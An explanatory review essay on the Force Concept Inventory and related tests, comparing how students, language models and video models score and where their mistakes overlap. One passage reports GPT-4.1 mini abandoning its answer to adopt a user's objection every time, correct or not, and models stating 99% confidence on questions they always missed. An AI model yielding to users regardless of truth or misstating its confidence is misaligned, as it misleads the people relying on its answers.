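Many students still choose these options after a physics course. *Modeling Instruction* (Jackson, Dukerich and Hestenes, 2008) reports that American high school students in traditional courses averaged 26% before teaching and 42% after it. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) lists published averages of 38%, 56% and 66% for undergraduates after teaching.

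Classes start at different levels, so Richard Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared them by normalised gain. This is the improvement a class made, divided by the most it could have made:

*g* = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

For the high school students, *g* = (42 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 0.22. A class that went from 70% to 86% would also gain 16 points, but its *g* would be 0.53, because it had only 30 points left to gain.

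Hake collected results from 62 courses with about 6,500 students. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 interactive courses, in which students worked on problems and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers, had an average gain of 0.48. A class that started at 26% would finish at about 43% with the first gain and 62% with the second. Hake didn't assign students to courses at random, and teachers with good results may have been more willing to send them in, so teaching method may not explain the whole difference.

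### Does the test measure one concept?

If students have a concept of Newton's third law, for example, those who get one question about it right should tend to get the others right too. In *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?* (1995), Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller looked for such groups of questions using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of answers that vary together. The answers of their high school and university students did not form groups that matched the test's six topics. Most questions were only loosely related, so Huffman and Heller doubted that the test measures a single concept of force and thought it more likely to measure separate bits of knowledge.

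Hestenes and Halloun replied the same year, in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, that the six topics describe Newton's theory, not how students think. Students who don't yet understand the theory have no reason to answer in a pattern that matches those topics. In their view, the total score is still meaningful because it shows how close a student is to Newtonian thinking.

Both sides could therefore accept that most students' ideas are not organised as Newton's are. That fits diSessa's knowledge in pieces, but it doesn't rule out McCloskey's shared impetus theory. Suppose all 100 students in a class hold the same impetus theory and get the same three questions wrong. Their answers are consistent, but a factor analysis would not group the three questions together, because it depends on differences between students. An analysis of right and wrong answers also ignores which wrong option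 each student chose. To find out whether a student has a coherent false theory, researchers have to check whether that student's wrong answers fit a single theory.

### How language models score

The language models of early 2023 couldn't read pictures, so researchers described the FCI's diagrams to them in words. *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics* (Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study by West in which GPT-4 answered at close to expert level and did much better than GPT-3.5. In another study from that year, GPT-4 scored over 80%.

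Aldazharova and colleagues then gave GPT-4 images of the questions, 40 times each, and it answered 57% correctly. The studies differ in other ways too, but the drop suggests that GPT-4 lost marks when it had to read the diagrams itself.

Kortemeyer and colleagues also used images to test its successor, GPT-4o, on dozens of physics inventories in a total of 35 languages. In every subject area except laboratory skills, it did better than the average undergraduate does after teaching. But its FCI score varied widely by language, from 74% in Polish and Portuguese to 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing. In Punjabi, it wrote about magnetic fields and charged particles that were not in the questions. In Tamil, it sometimes explained the physics correctly and then picked the wrong letter. The researchers couldn't check most of the translations, so some of the gap may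 come from the tests themselves. The low scores don't show that GPT-4o lacked the physics, since it could use that physics in other languages.

Three later studies cover newer models:

- Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used 102 questions from four inventories on graphs of motion, electromagnetism, optics and quantum physics, and all but two questions required the model to interpret an image.
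- Reid and Galloway, in *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, repeated the FCI test on GPT-4o and added GPT-5.2, asking each question 10 times.
- Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, used a new 21-question test about how motion looks to different observers, such as someone on a moving boat. They asked each question 30 times.

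| Who took the test | Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | FCI | 57% | Aldazharova and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | FCI | 69% | Reid and Galloway |
| GPT-5.2 | FCI | 86% | Reid and Galloway |
| 15 models from mid-2025 or earlier | Four other inventories | 21% to about 76% | Polverini and Gregorcic |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | New test | 73% | Tufino and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | New test | 85–86% | Tufino and colleagues |
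| Gemini 3 Pro | New test | 89% | Tufino and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | New test | 97% | Tufino and colleagues |
| 267 first-year physics students, after teaching | New test | 62% | Tufino and colleagues |

More expensive models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro did not beat the lighter, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on any question. When Tufino and colleagues repeated the test with different settings and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, the gap shrank but Flash stayed ahead. Models released since then may score higher.

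### Has the model seen the questions before?

The FCI has been in use for more than thirty years, and people have posted its questions and answers online. A model might have learned them from its training text, which AI researchers call contamination. A student could also get full marks by memorising the answers, but teachers can make that unlikely by not letting students see the test beforehand.

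Asking a model to reproduce a test's questions is one way to check whether it has memorised them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) did this with personality questionnaires, asking models to reconstruct a question from the questionnaire's name and the question's number, or to fill in a missing keyword. Researchers could do the same with the FCI, though a model that can recite a question might still work out the answer for itself.

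Another way to check for memorisation is to reword the questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a model should do equally well on a question and its paraphrase if it has the skill, but better on the original if it has memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tried this with MMLU, a general exam for language models, and most of the six models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original. The largest drops were in law and ethics, so the result is weak evidence about physics.

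A model can also score lower on a reworded question because it misreads the new wording. One question in the new test originally asked about a frame of reference "comoving" with an object. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 3% of the time, because it often took the word in a specialised sense. When Tufino and colleagues changed "comoving" to "attached", its accuracy rose to 80%. GPT-5.2 could not have memorised either version, so the difference came from the wording alone.

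Reid and Galloway used isomorphic questions, which test the same physics in a different setting. They wrote new versions of five FCI questions that have no diagrams. A new setting can easily change the physics by accident. If the man's fridge became a boat and its engine pushed twice as hard, the boat would speed up until the water's growing resistance balanced the engine again, and then continue at a higher steady speed. This is one of the wrong answers to the fridge question. With only five questions, the comparison could also miss a modest effect of memorisation.

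Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, altered the FCI's question about a ball whirled on a string so that a different letter was correct. A model that had memorised the original letter would get the altered question wrong. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting chose the correct path in 77.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 45% for o3 and 20% for GPT-4.1.

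GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that it had not simply memorised the answers. It was right only 7 times out of 40 about the forces on an office chair at rest, and 5 out of 40 about the forces on a tennis ball in flight. Neither question has a diagram, so misread pictures can't explain these failures.

The best evidence against memorisation comes from the new test, which had not appeared online when Tufino and colleagues used it. The models scored between 73% and 97%, so they must have had some ability to apply physics to unfamiliar questions. However, many textbooks cover the same physics, so the models may have learned from similar problems.

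### Misread diagrams

In *An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o's Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories*, Gao, Merzdorf and colleagues found that GPT-4o got all 10 of the FCI's text-only questions right, but only 10 of the 20 with images.

In one FCI question, which closely resembles the C-shaped tube problem, a ball leaves a curved channel on a frictionless table. GPT-4 got it wrong all 40 times. In one attempt, it explained the physics correctly but then chose a curved path and called it straight. In another, it left the table out of its explanation and argued that gravity would bend the path. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice answers could not tell these two mistakes apart.

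Dunlap and colleagues found the same problem with the ball on a string. All the models said in some form that the ball would leave along the tangent, the straight line in its direction of travel, but many picked the wrong arrow.

Tufino and colleagues describe a question about how fast a drone moves as seen from a boat when the drone flies at right angles to the boat's direction. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the answer is √(4² + 3²), or 5 metres per second. Whatever the two speeds, the drone looks faster from the moving boat than from the shore, and about 84% of the students knew this. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, answered in all 30 attempts that it could not tell without numbers. It misread the picture as showing the drone flying partly in the boat's direction, in which case the answer would depend on the speeds.

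Extra reasoning corrected mistakes in physics more reliably than mistakes in reading pictures. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a question about a pendulum in free fall, but its accuracy on the drone question stayed near zero.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Hestenes and Halloun worried most about false positives on the FCI, where a student picks the right answer for a wrong reason. They thought students who understood Newton's laws would seldom choose a wrong answer. Aldazharova and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4. It gave at least one wrong answer with correct reasoning on 14 of the 30 questions, but only one right answer with wrong reasoning in all 1,200 attempts. GPT-4's low score on the image version therefore probably understates how well it could reason about physics.

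The single false positive came from the original version of the fridge question. GPT-4 ignored friction and said that doubling the force would double the acceleration. But the object was moving at a steady speed, so its acceleration was zero, and doubling that would give zero. GPT-4 still chose the correct option, that the speed keeps increasing. It got this question right only 11 times out of 40. One of its mistakes was to argue that friction would grow as the object sped up, which is true of a boat but not of this object.

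The number of false positives depends on what researchers check. Tufino and colleagues also coded how each model described the picture. On a question about a container of water sliding down a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the pictures in 23 of 30 attempts but always chose the right answer, because its error concerned one of the wrong options.

GPT-5.2 made a worse mistake when the slope was rough. Friction makes the water's surface less steep than the slope, by an angle whose tangent is the coefficient of friction. On a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of 0.2, the surface tilts about 19 degrees. In one answer, GPT-5.2 argued that the surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, but it picked the correct option because it also misread the picture.

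The written explanations judged in these studies may not reflect the process that produced the answers. One person also coded most of the answers in the study by Tufino and colleagues. But a correct multiple-choice answer is clearly weaker evidence of understanding when the explanation given for it is impossible.

### What a near-perfect score supports

Hestenes and Halloun treated a score of 60% as roughly the point at which a student begins to think in Newtonian terms, and 85% as the threshold for mastery. Suppose a student who has not seen the test before scores 28 out of 30 under supervision. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the student has rejected the most common misconceptions in many different situations. It is reasonable to conclude that the student can apply Newton's laws to simple problems, but not that the student can do harder calculations or has lost all of the old beliefs.

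The same score supports fewer conclusions when it comes from a language model, because the model may have seen the questions, and because the wrong options are based on people's mistakes rather than on the ways a model might go wrong. The score shows that the model can pick Newtonian answers to these questions in the language and format tested. A high score on unpublished questions is stronger evidence that the model can apply familiar physics to new cases. Neither result shows that the model represents the ball, the fridge or the drone internally.

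A high average is also weak evidence of how a model will do on any particular question. Reid and Galloway found that models sometimes reported 99% confidence on questions they always got wrong. A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it when a user objects. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same wrong arrow for the ball on a string in all 40 attempts. But when Dunlap and colleagues gave it a chat history in which it had answered and a user had objected, it switched to the user's answer every time, whether or not that answer was correct.

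## Do language models make the same physics mistakes as people?

A student and a language model can both miss a question about the forces on a tossed coin without making the same mistake, since they may choose different wrong answers. Even if both choose the same wrong answer, such as an upward force on the rising coin, their reasons may differ. They might also share a reason, for example if both treat the force of the throw as something the coin carries with it.

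Missing the same questions as students is weak evidence that a model shares their beliefs, partly because such overlap often happens by chance. If a test has 30 questions, including 12 that most students miss, a model that misses 10 will miss about four of those 12 on average, even if its difficulties are unrelated to the students' (10 × 12/30 = 4). A model and students can also miss the same question for different reasons. On the FCI question about a curved channel, for example, GPT-4 once explained the physics correctly and then misread a curved path as straight.

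### How to measure matching wrong answers

An FCI question has four wrong options. A model that picks among them at random will choose the students' most common wrong answer a quarter of the time. If it gets 20 questions wrong, about five of its answers should match the students' by chance. Twelve or more would match by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The questions have to be different because repeated attempts at one question may only repeat one quirk. If students also favour the wrong arrow that GPT-4.1 mini chose in all 40 attempts at the ball on a string, that counts as one match, not 40. A baseline of one quarter can also be too low, because a model that rules out one implausible option and guesses among the other three will match the students a third of the time without sharing any of their beliefs.

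A match also means more when most students who get the question wrong choose the same option. Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*, measure this with a concentration factor, *C*. It is 0 when students spread evenly over the options and 1 when they all choose the same one. If *N* students answer a question with *m* options, and *nᵢ* of them choose option *i*, then

*C* = √*m*/(√*m* − 1) × (√(Σ*nᵢ*²)/*N* − 1/√*m*)

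Suppose 100 students split 50, 10, 30, 5 and 5 over five options.

1. The squares of these numbers add up to 3,550. The square root is 59.6, and dividing by 100 gives 0.596.
2. An even split would give 1/√5, or 0.447, so the difference is 0.149.
3. Multiplying by √5/(√5 − 1), or 1.81, gives *C* = 0.27.

*C* is also high when nearly everyone is right, so Bao and Redish use a second version that covers only the wrong answers. With five options, it is twice the difference between √(Σ*nᵢ*²)/*N* and ½. Both the sum and *N* leave out the correct answers. If the 50 students in the example were right, the wrong answers have a concentration of 0.30. If the 30 were right, their concentration is 0.47, because most of the other students chose the same distractor.

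Bao and Redish applied this to 778 students, mostly future engineers, at the University of Maryland. Before the course, only 22% answered one question about Newton's third law correctly, and 68% chose the same distractor, which accounted for about 87% of the wrong answers. A model that chose this distractor in half of its wrong answers would be choosing it more often than chance but less often than the students did. On two other questions, the students' wrong answers were spread so widely that a model matching them would be little evidence of a shared misconception.

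The order of the options can also produce false matches. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that language models are highly sensitive to the order of the information they receive. Bao and Redish list the students' most common wrong answer to each of eight questions about force, and four of these answers are option C. A model that tended to choose C when unsure could match the students on half of these questions without having any misconception about force. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the options.

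### Student-like mistakes in an early ChatGPT

*ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* (Wheeler and Scherr, 2023) found that ChatGPT's answers were consistent with a correct understanding of the theory, but that it often made mistakes when applying the theory to a particular case. Many of these mistakes resembled students' misconceptions. The study tested the first public version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, so the finding describes a model that is now outdated.

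Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt quote several of the answers in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, a longer version that adds chemistry. In one FCI question, a puck slides over a frictionless surface and gets a kick at right angles to its path. ChatGPT added the puck's original speed to the speed the kick alone would have given it, a common mistake among students. For speeds of 5 and 12 metres per second, this method gives 17. The correct speed is √(5² + 12²), or 13, because the two velocities are at right angles.

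Other answers looked less like a student's. ChatGPT's answer to one question was that a ball whirled on a string would leave along the tangent when the string broke, but would also curve inwards because the person holding the string "is also moving in the circular path". A student who draws a curve usually thinks the ball has kept a tendency to turn. The reasons are different, but someone who compared only the paths might count these as the same mistake.

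ChatGPT also did badly on different topics from the students. It averaged 88% on the questions about Newton's third law, its best topic, and 23% on those about the description of motion. On two of the third-law questions, only 22% and 33% of the Maryland students answered correctly before their course. Most of the others thought that the larger or more active object exerts the larger force. ChatGPT may have done well on these questions because the answer follows almost directly from a sentence that is standard in mechanics textbooks.

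Wheeler and colleagues judged how closely ChatGPT's mistakes resembled students' by reading its answers. They didn't count how often it chose the wrong answers that students choose most. Their quotations are good evidence that it sometimes made student-like mistakes, but they don't show how often it did.

The prompt matters too. In two of the eight runs, the prompt gave ChatGPT a role to play. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) investigated whether GPT-4 could answer the FCI as if it were a student from a particular group. A model that makes student-like mistakes on request may be imitating students, so a fair comparison requires prompting it for the correct answer.

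### Mistakes few people would make

*How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023) describes mistakes that feel "uncanny" to a human reader. In one example, from an earlier study by Gregorcic and Pendrill, ChatGPT said that an object thrown straight up keeps rising after reaching its highest point. No theory of motion, whether true or false, allows this, because an object that is still rising has not reached its highest point. A student with the impetus belief gives the wrong reason for the object's fall but still expects it to fall.

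Polverini and Gregorcic suggest that such mistakes happen partly because language models have no experience of the world outside text. They also note that models can make mistakes that mirror learners' difficulties, so the two kinds of error can occur together. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning failures that come from lacking an ability people have from those that copy a human bias.

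It can be hard to tell which kind a particular mistake is. Polverini and Gregorcic asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 which of two objects has more momentum if they have different masses but the same kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared). Suppose both have 8 joules of kinetic energy, with masses of 1 and 4 kilograms. The lighter one moves at 4 metres per second and has a momentum of 4 units, while the heavier one moves at 2 metres per second and has a momentum of 8. ChatGPT correctly chose the heavier object in four of eight attempts. In one of the others, it wrote down the right formulas and then argued that the lighter object's extra speed would more than make up for its smaller mass. A student might argue this too, but the switching between answers could also come from randomness in how a model picks its words.

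Nobody tested people on the ever-rising object, but it's safe to assume that few adults would make that mistake. Some of the preschoolers in diSessa's study, however, said that little lobsters caused the forces, so a mistake that seems inhuman by adult standards may be closer to the kind a four-year-old makes.

Multiple-choice tests can hide mistakes that are unlike those people make. The wrong options on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) come from students, so a model's misconception about motion may not match any of them. The model then has to choose either the correct answer or a student's mistake. Counting how often models choose the same wrong answers as students can therefore make models look more like people than they are, and only an open-ended question would reveal the difference.

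### Towers, pulleys and gears

Tests with pictures let researchers directly compare the judgements of models and people. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed five vision-language models photographs of towers of two to four blocks and asked whether each tower was stable. People were right 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, and the other four models did not do significantly better than chance.

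A model as accurate as people might still make different mistakes. If two observers are each right 65.6% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on only about 55% of towers. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues therefore also measured how well models' judgements accounted for individual people's judgements. GPT-4V's judgements accounted for about 7% of the variation, compared with about 35% for the average judgement of all the people. No other model's judgements showed any relation to people's.

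Some failures had no obvious human counterpart. When rating from 0 to 100 how responsible a block was for keeping the others up, Claude 3 and one other model always answered 100, and two more always answered 50. People's ratings varied from block to block. A constant answer doesn't show a false belief about towers, because it doesn't depend on the tower.

*Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models, including GPT-4o, and nine college students on 155 picture problems about stability, pulleys, gears, levers, moving objects and liquids. The students did better in all six areas. They did best on pulleys, getting close to 90% correct, while the models averaged about 50%. Larger models did better overall but not on gears or liquids.

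Sun and colleagues suggest the models may be unable to simulate a mechanism as people do. But they compare only accuracy, so the models could have failed for other reasons. The comparison also favoured people, because they rewrote questions that too few participants could answer within 90 seconds. The very large models did particularly well on pulleys, possibly because they had learned patterns from teaching materials, in which pulleys are common. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

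### Worlds where people's mistakes are correct

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* provides newer evidence about the mistakes frontier models make. Its author preregistered the study, fixing the predictions, prompts and pass criteria before collecting any data. The models had to infer the laws of three imaginary worlds without using words such as "inertia", "friction" or "energy".

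In one description of the *F* = *mv* world, a block stops the instant someone stops pulling it. In another, a stone released from a moving hand drops straight down. Both descriptions would be wrong in our world, and both resemble beliefs from earlier sections. The belief that the stone drops straight down is true in the *F* = *mv* world, and so is the idea that doubling the push doubles the speed, which is behind one of the wrong answers to the fridge question.

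In the world based on Aristotle's mechanics, heavier objects fall faster and a cart stops when nobody is pushing it. An arrow keeps flying after it leaves the bow, which seems to conflict with the rule about the cart. A model could pass the test by pointing out the conflict or by explaining the flight with an impetus that fades.

The table shows how many of five runs each model passed.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
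|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row understates how well the models handled the physics. In all five runs, GPT-5.5 inferred the correct law and applied it throughout, but it failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. On the physics alone, the models passed 9 of the 15 runs. Gemini had the most trouble. In four runs, it brought Newton's second law back in while inferring the rules.

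Models also brought Newtonian ideas into a world that followed Aristotle's physics. Claude once wrote that an object "speeds up, slows down, or holds steady", although none of the descriptions mentioned a fall that changed speed. These models mistakenly applied Newton's laws in place of laws that resemble naive physics, which is the opposite of the mistake physics students tend to make.

Gemini made one mistake that resembles the human straight-down belief. In two runs in Aristotle's world, it predicted that an arrow would fall straight down as soon as it left the bow. But the mistake seems to have come from applying an incomplete rule too widely. Gemini had inferred that forced motion stops when the push stops but had found no explanation for the arrow's flight.

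In Decay World, every quantity that an observer can measure directly shrinks by 1% per second. A spring that first swings 10 centimetres to each side swings 3.7 centimetres (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 seconds. The same rate applies to the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the size of a marble's orbit. The models made 60 numerical predictions and got 37 right. The other 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong amount.

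Most of these errors came from treating energy as the quantity that decays. In standard physics, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of the distance it swings. If the energy shrank by 1% per second, the spring would still swing about 6.1 centimetres after 100 seconds. Making this error requires knowledge that most people with naive beliefs about motion don't have.

In 8 of the 15 Decay World runs, the model also failed at an earlier stage. It did not infer a complete and correct set of rules, most often because it missed that one rate applied to all four kinds of system. It could describe how the spring, the cup and the top each decayed without connecting them. People also treat situations with the same physics as unrelated, as many did with the ball and the bomb.

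No people took this test, so it can't show whether people would do better or worse than the models. Some failures may reflect the strict rules, since a model failed if it used a forbidden word even to say that the idea did not apply. Two language models judged the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. Each model had only five runs in each world, so the differences between models are uncertain.

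### What happens as models improve

Human-like mistakes on standard questions have probably become rarer, if only because newer models make fewer mistakes of any kind. Many of the remaining mistakes look different from people's. GPT-3.5 added speeds in different directions, as students do. Newer models have described the path of the ball on a string correctly and then picked the wrong arrow, or misread the picture of the drone and the boat.

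These results don't form a clean trend. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 written descriptions of the diagrams, so it couldn't misread a picture, an error that can hide what a model would otherwise have predicted about the motion. The newer models also took different tests.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining mistakes have changed. In the traditional classes Bao and Redish studied, the average score rose from 49% to 58% over the course, but the concentration of the wrong answers barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.36. On one question about the forces on an object, the share of correct answers rose from 24% to 49%, and the wrong answers became more alike, with their concentration rising from 0.29 to 0.55. Many students had learned that a surface pushes up on an object but still added a force in the direction of motion.

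The same could happen with models, but a high score leaves few mistakes to study. A model that gets 28 out of 30 on the FCI makes only two mistakes, and both would match the students' most common wrong answers by chance one time in 16. To find out whether the impetus and straight-down beliefs persist in reasoning models, researchers would need many new problems about tubes, bombs and tossed coins that the models still sometimes get wrong. They would also need students' answers to the same problems, and explanations from both groups, to tell whether models and students share a belief or just chose the same wrong option.

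## Do video models fail where people fail?

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides a large set of problems that people and video models both sometimes get wrong. It has 1,200 simulated test clips of simple objects, 150 in each of eight scenarios. The question is always whether a red object will touch a yellow one before everything stops moving, and the answer is yes for half of the clips. About 100 people judged each clip after watching its first 1.5 seconds.

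In 2021, no model that worked from video came close to people's accuracy. Some models that were given the exact position of every object did about as well as people in many scenarios, so the main difficulty seemed to be extracting that information from the video. Newer video models are nearly as accurate as people, so researchers can now ask whether they also make the same mistakes as people.

### Similar scores on different clips

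In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the clips to the encoders V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 and DINOv2, the last of which processes each frame as a separate picture. Encoders don't output answers, so they added a readout, a smaller network that converts an encoder's internal activity into a yes or no. They trained eight readouts for each encoder on about 8,000 other clips labeled with the correct answers, and left the encoders unchanged.

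V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% on average and people scored 74.2%. The other two encoders scored about 67%. Li and colleagues then compared the majority vote of V-JEPA 2's eight readouts on each clip with the majority vote of the people. The two votes disagreed on 26.4% of clips, whereas the majority votes of two random halves of the people disagreed on only 4.8%.

| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 (%) | People (%) | Difference (points) |
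|---|---|---|---|
| Linking: objects attached to each other | 75.6 | 63.8 | +11.8 |
| Containment: objects that may hold others | 80.8 | 76.0 | +4.8 |
| Towers: stacks that may fall | 80.3 | 75.5 | +4.8 |
| Collision: two objects that may meet | 83.8 | 80.3 | +3.5 |
| Drop: objects that fall and bounce | 69.7 | 74.0 | −4.3 |
| Cloth: fabric that falls over objects | 60.9 | 67.7 | −6.8 |
| Dominoes: chains of collisions | 58.2 | 68.7 | −10.5 |
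| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 | −11.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models do well when the layout of the scene is enough to give the answer, and that people do better when they have to follow what happens next. The dominoes result fits this, since V-JEPA 2 scored little better on chains of collisions than the 50% expected from guessing.

Other rows fit less well. Li and colleagues call linking a geometric scenario, but they explain DINOv2's score of only 60.7% on it by saying that the order of events is critical. They also don't rely on the rolling result alone, because some of those clips depend on details of how the simulator drew a ledge.

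### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who answer yes or no will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, *κ*, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge's answer is yes. Suppose the people's vote is yes on 55% of clips and the model's answer is yes on 40%. If their answers were unrelated, both would be yes on 22% of clips (0.55 × 0.40) and both no on 27% (0.45 × 0.60), so they would agree on 49%.

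Those two yes rates are invented, but the actual agreement expected by chance was also close to 49%. V-JEPA 2 and the people agreed on 73.6% of clips, so *κ* = (0.736 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.48. By comparison, *κ* was 0.91 between the two halves of the human group and 0.80 between two halves of the model's readouts.

### Agreement between judges who are usually right

A kappa of 0.48 doesn't show that the model and the people share mistakes, because two fairly accurate judges agree often just by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a different chance level to remove this effect. They record only whether each answer was right or wrong. If two judges have accuracies *p* and *q* and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the questions:

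chance agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

They then put this value into the formula for kappa and call the result error consistency. For accuracies of 73.2% and 74.2%, chance agreement is 0.543 + 0.069, or about 61%. The observed agreement is still 73.6%, because two judges who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are either both right or both wrong. Error consistency is therefore (0.736 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.32.

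This is only an estimate, because the accuracies are averages over individuals while the agreement is between majority votes. A majority is often more accurate than its average member. In Bear and colleagues' data, 68% of the clips were judged correctly by more than about two thirds of people, and 10% by fewer than a third. If the majority was right on half of the remaining 22%, its accuracy was about 79%. Using that figure lowers the error consistency to about 0.28.

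V-JEPA 2 tends to fail where people fail, but the overlap is far from complete. Both estimates are well above zero. The votes disagree on 26.4% of clips, and they would disagree on nearly 40% if the mistakes were unrelated.

### How unusual is 26.4%?

The 4.8% figure makes the model look more unusual than it is, because it reflects how stable a majority vote is rather than how often individuals disagree. If 70% of people say yes to a clip, two people picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but two groups of 50 will almost always both have a yes majority.

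It is fairer to compare V-JEPA 2's disagreement with the majority to that of a single person. Li and colleagues report that on the clips most people got wrong, the average person was right 30.7% of the time. If these make up about 21% of all clips, as Bear and colleagues' figures suggest, a typical person is right when most people are wrong on about 6% of all clips. By a similar calculation, that person is wrong when most people are right on about 11%. A typical person therefore disagrees with the majority on about 18% of clips, and V-JEPA 2 does so about one and a half times as often, rather than five and a half times.

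The model's eight readouts all use the same encoder and differ only in the random starting point of their training. Their kappa of 0.80 shows that training a readout gives fairly repeatable results, but two separately trained copies of V-JEPA 2 might agree less. Different encoders agreed with each other on only about 72–77% of clips, about as often as V-JEPA 2 agreed with people.

The encoders' mistakes overlap more with each other than with people's. On average, two encoders both failed on 41% of the clips that at least one of them got wrong. For an encoder and the human majority, the figure was 26%. The encoders make more mistakes than the human majority, which makes overlap by chance more likely, but chance explains only a small part of this gap.

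Some of the shared mistakes may come from the readouts. People practised on ten clips with feedback, whereas the readouts trained on about 1,000 labelled clips for each scenario. V-JEPA 2's readouts scored 90.6% on those training clips and 73.2% on new ones, so they had partly learned patterns that didn't carry over. Those patterns could affect the answers even if the encoder represented the motion well.

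### Which clips produce disagreement?

The simulator records everything that happens in a clip, so Li and colleagues could look for features that predict disagreement between readouts and people. They tried to predict how much the share of yes answers would differ between the two groups, using 89 features: 19 fixed properties of the scene, such as mass and friction; 47 measures of motion before the clip was cut off; and 23 measures of what happened afterwards.

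Li and colleagues measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best result from the 66 features available before the cut-off was −0.32, which is worse than guessing the average. The 23 features from after the cut-off gave 0.29. They think this is consistent with the models relying on regularities in the visible scene instead of simulating what happens next.

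However, the later features are tied to the correct answer, since they include facts such as when objects touched. A readout that answered no too often would disagree with people mostly on clips where the objects do touch. The later features would predict this disagreement, but that would not be evidence about simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result is suggestive rather than conclusive for this reason.

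Reported disagreement was also lower when the objects had already touched by the cut-off, at 10.5% compared with 26.8% for the rest. But only 3.2% of clips showed this, so the lower figure represents about four disagreements.

The "strategies" in the paper's title are also correlations. For each model and for the people, the researchers fitted an equation that used 37 features to predict which clips the majority would get right. They compared the weights in these equations. The similarity was 0.60 to 0.75 between pairs of models and 0.27 to 0.34 between models and people, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This shows that different features make clips hard for models and for people, but not how either reaches an answer.

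Two judges who make different mistakes may still use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues argue that judges with the same strategy should make mistakes on the same items. But on one picture-recognition task, the error consistency between individual people was only 0.331, although people presumably recognise pictures in similar ways. Random noise in perception or attention can lead two people to make mistakes on different pictures. The error consistency between people and the image-recognition network ResNet-50 was only 0.068 on that task, which is harder to explain by noise alone.

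### Physical quantities inside the encoders

Joseph and colleagues looked for physical quantities directly by attaching probes to each layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. One set of probes classified clips as possible or impossible. In the impossible clips, an object might vanish, change shape or jump to another path. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose sharply from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output.

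The probes could read a ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. To test whether representing direction and detecting impossible events depend on the same processing, Joseph and colleagues blocked the parts of those layers that compare nearby places and moments. In the strongest version of this test, the *R*² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at recognising objects in still pictures hardly changed.

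Both abilities therefore depend on some of the same processing, but the encoder doesn't seem to store their results together. A physics engine keeps one record of each object's direction and uses it for every prediction. In the encoder, the activity patterns that carry direction are almost unrelated to those that separate possible from impossible events. Direction is also spread over dozens of dimensions of the network's activity. When the researchers tried to change the direction by altering only one of these dimensions, the probes' reading was still more than 80 degrees from the target, but altering all of them together reduced the error to less than half a degree.

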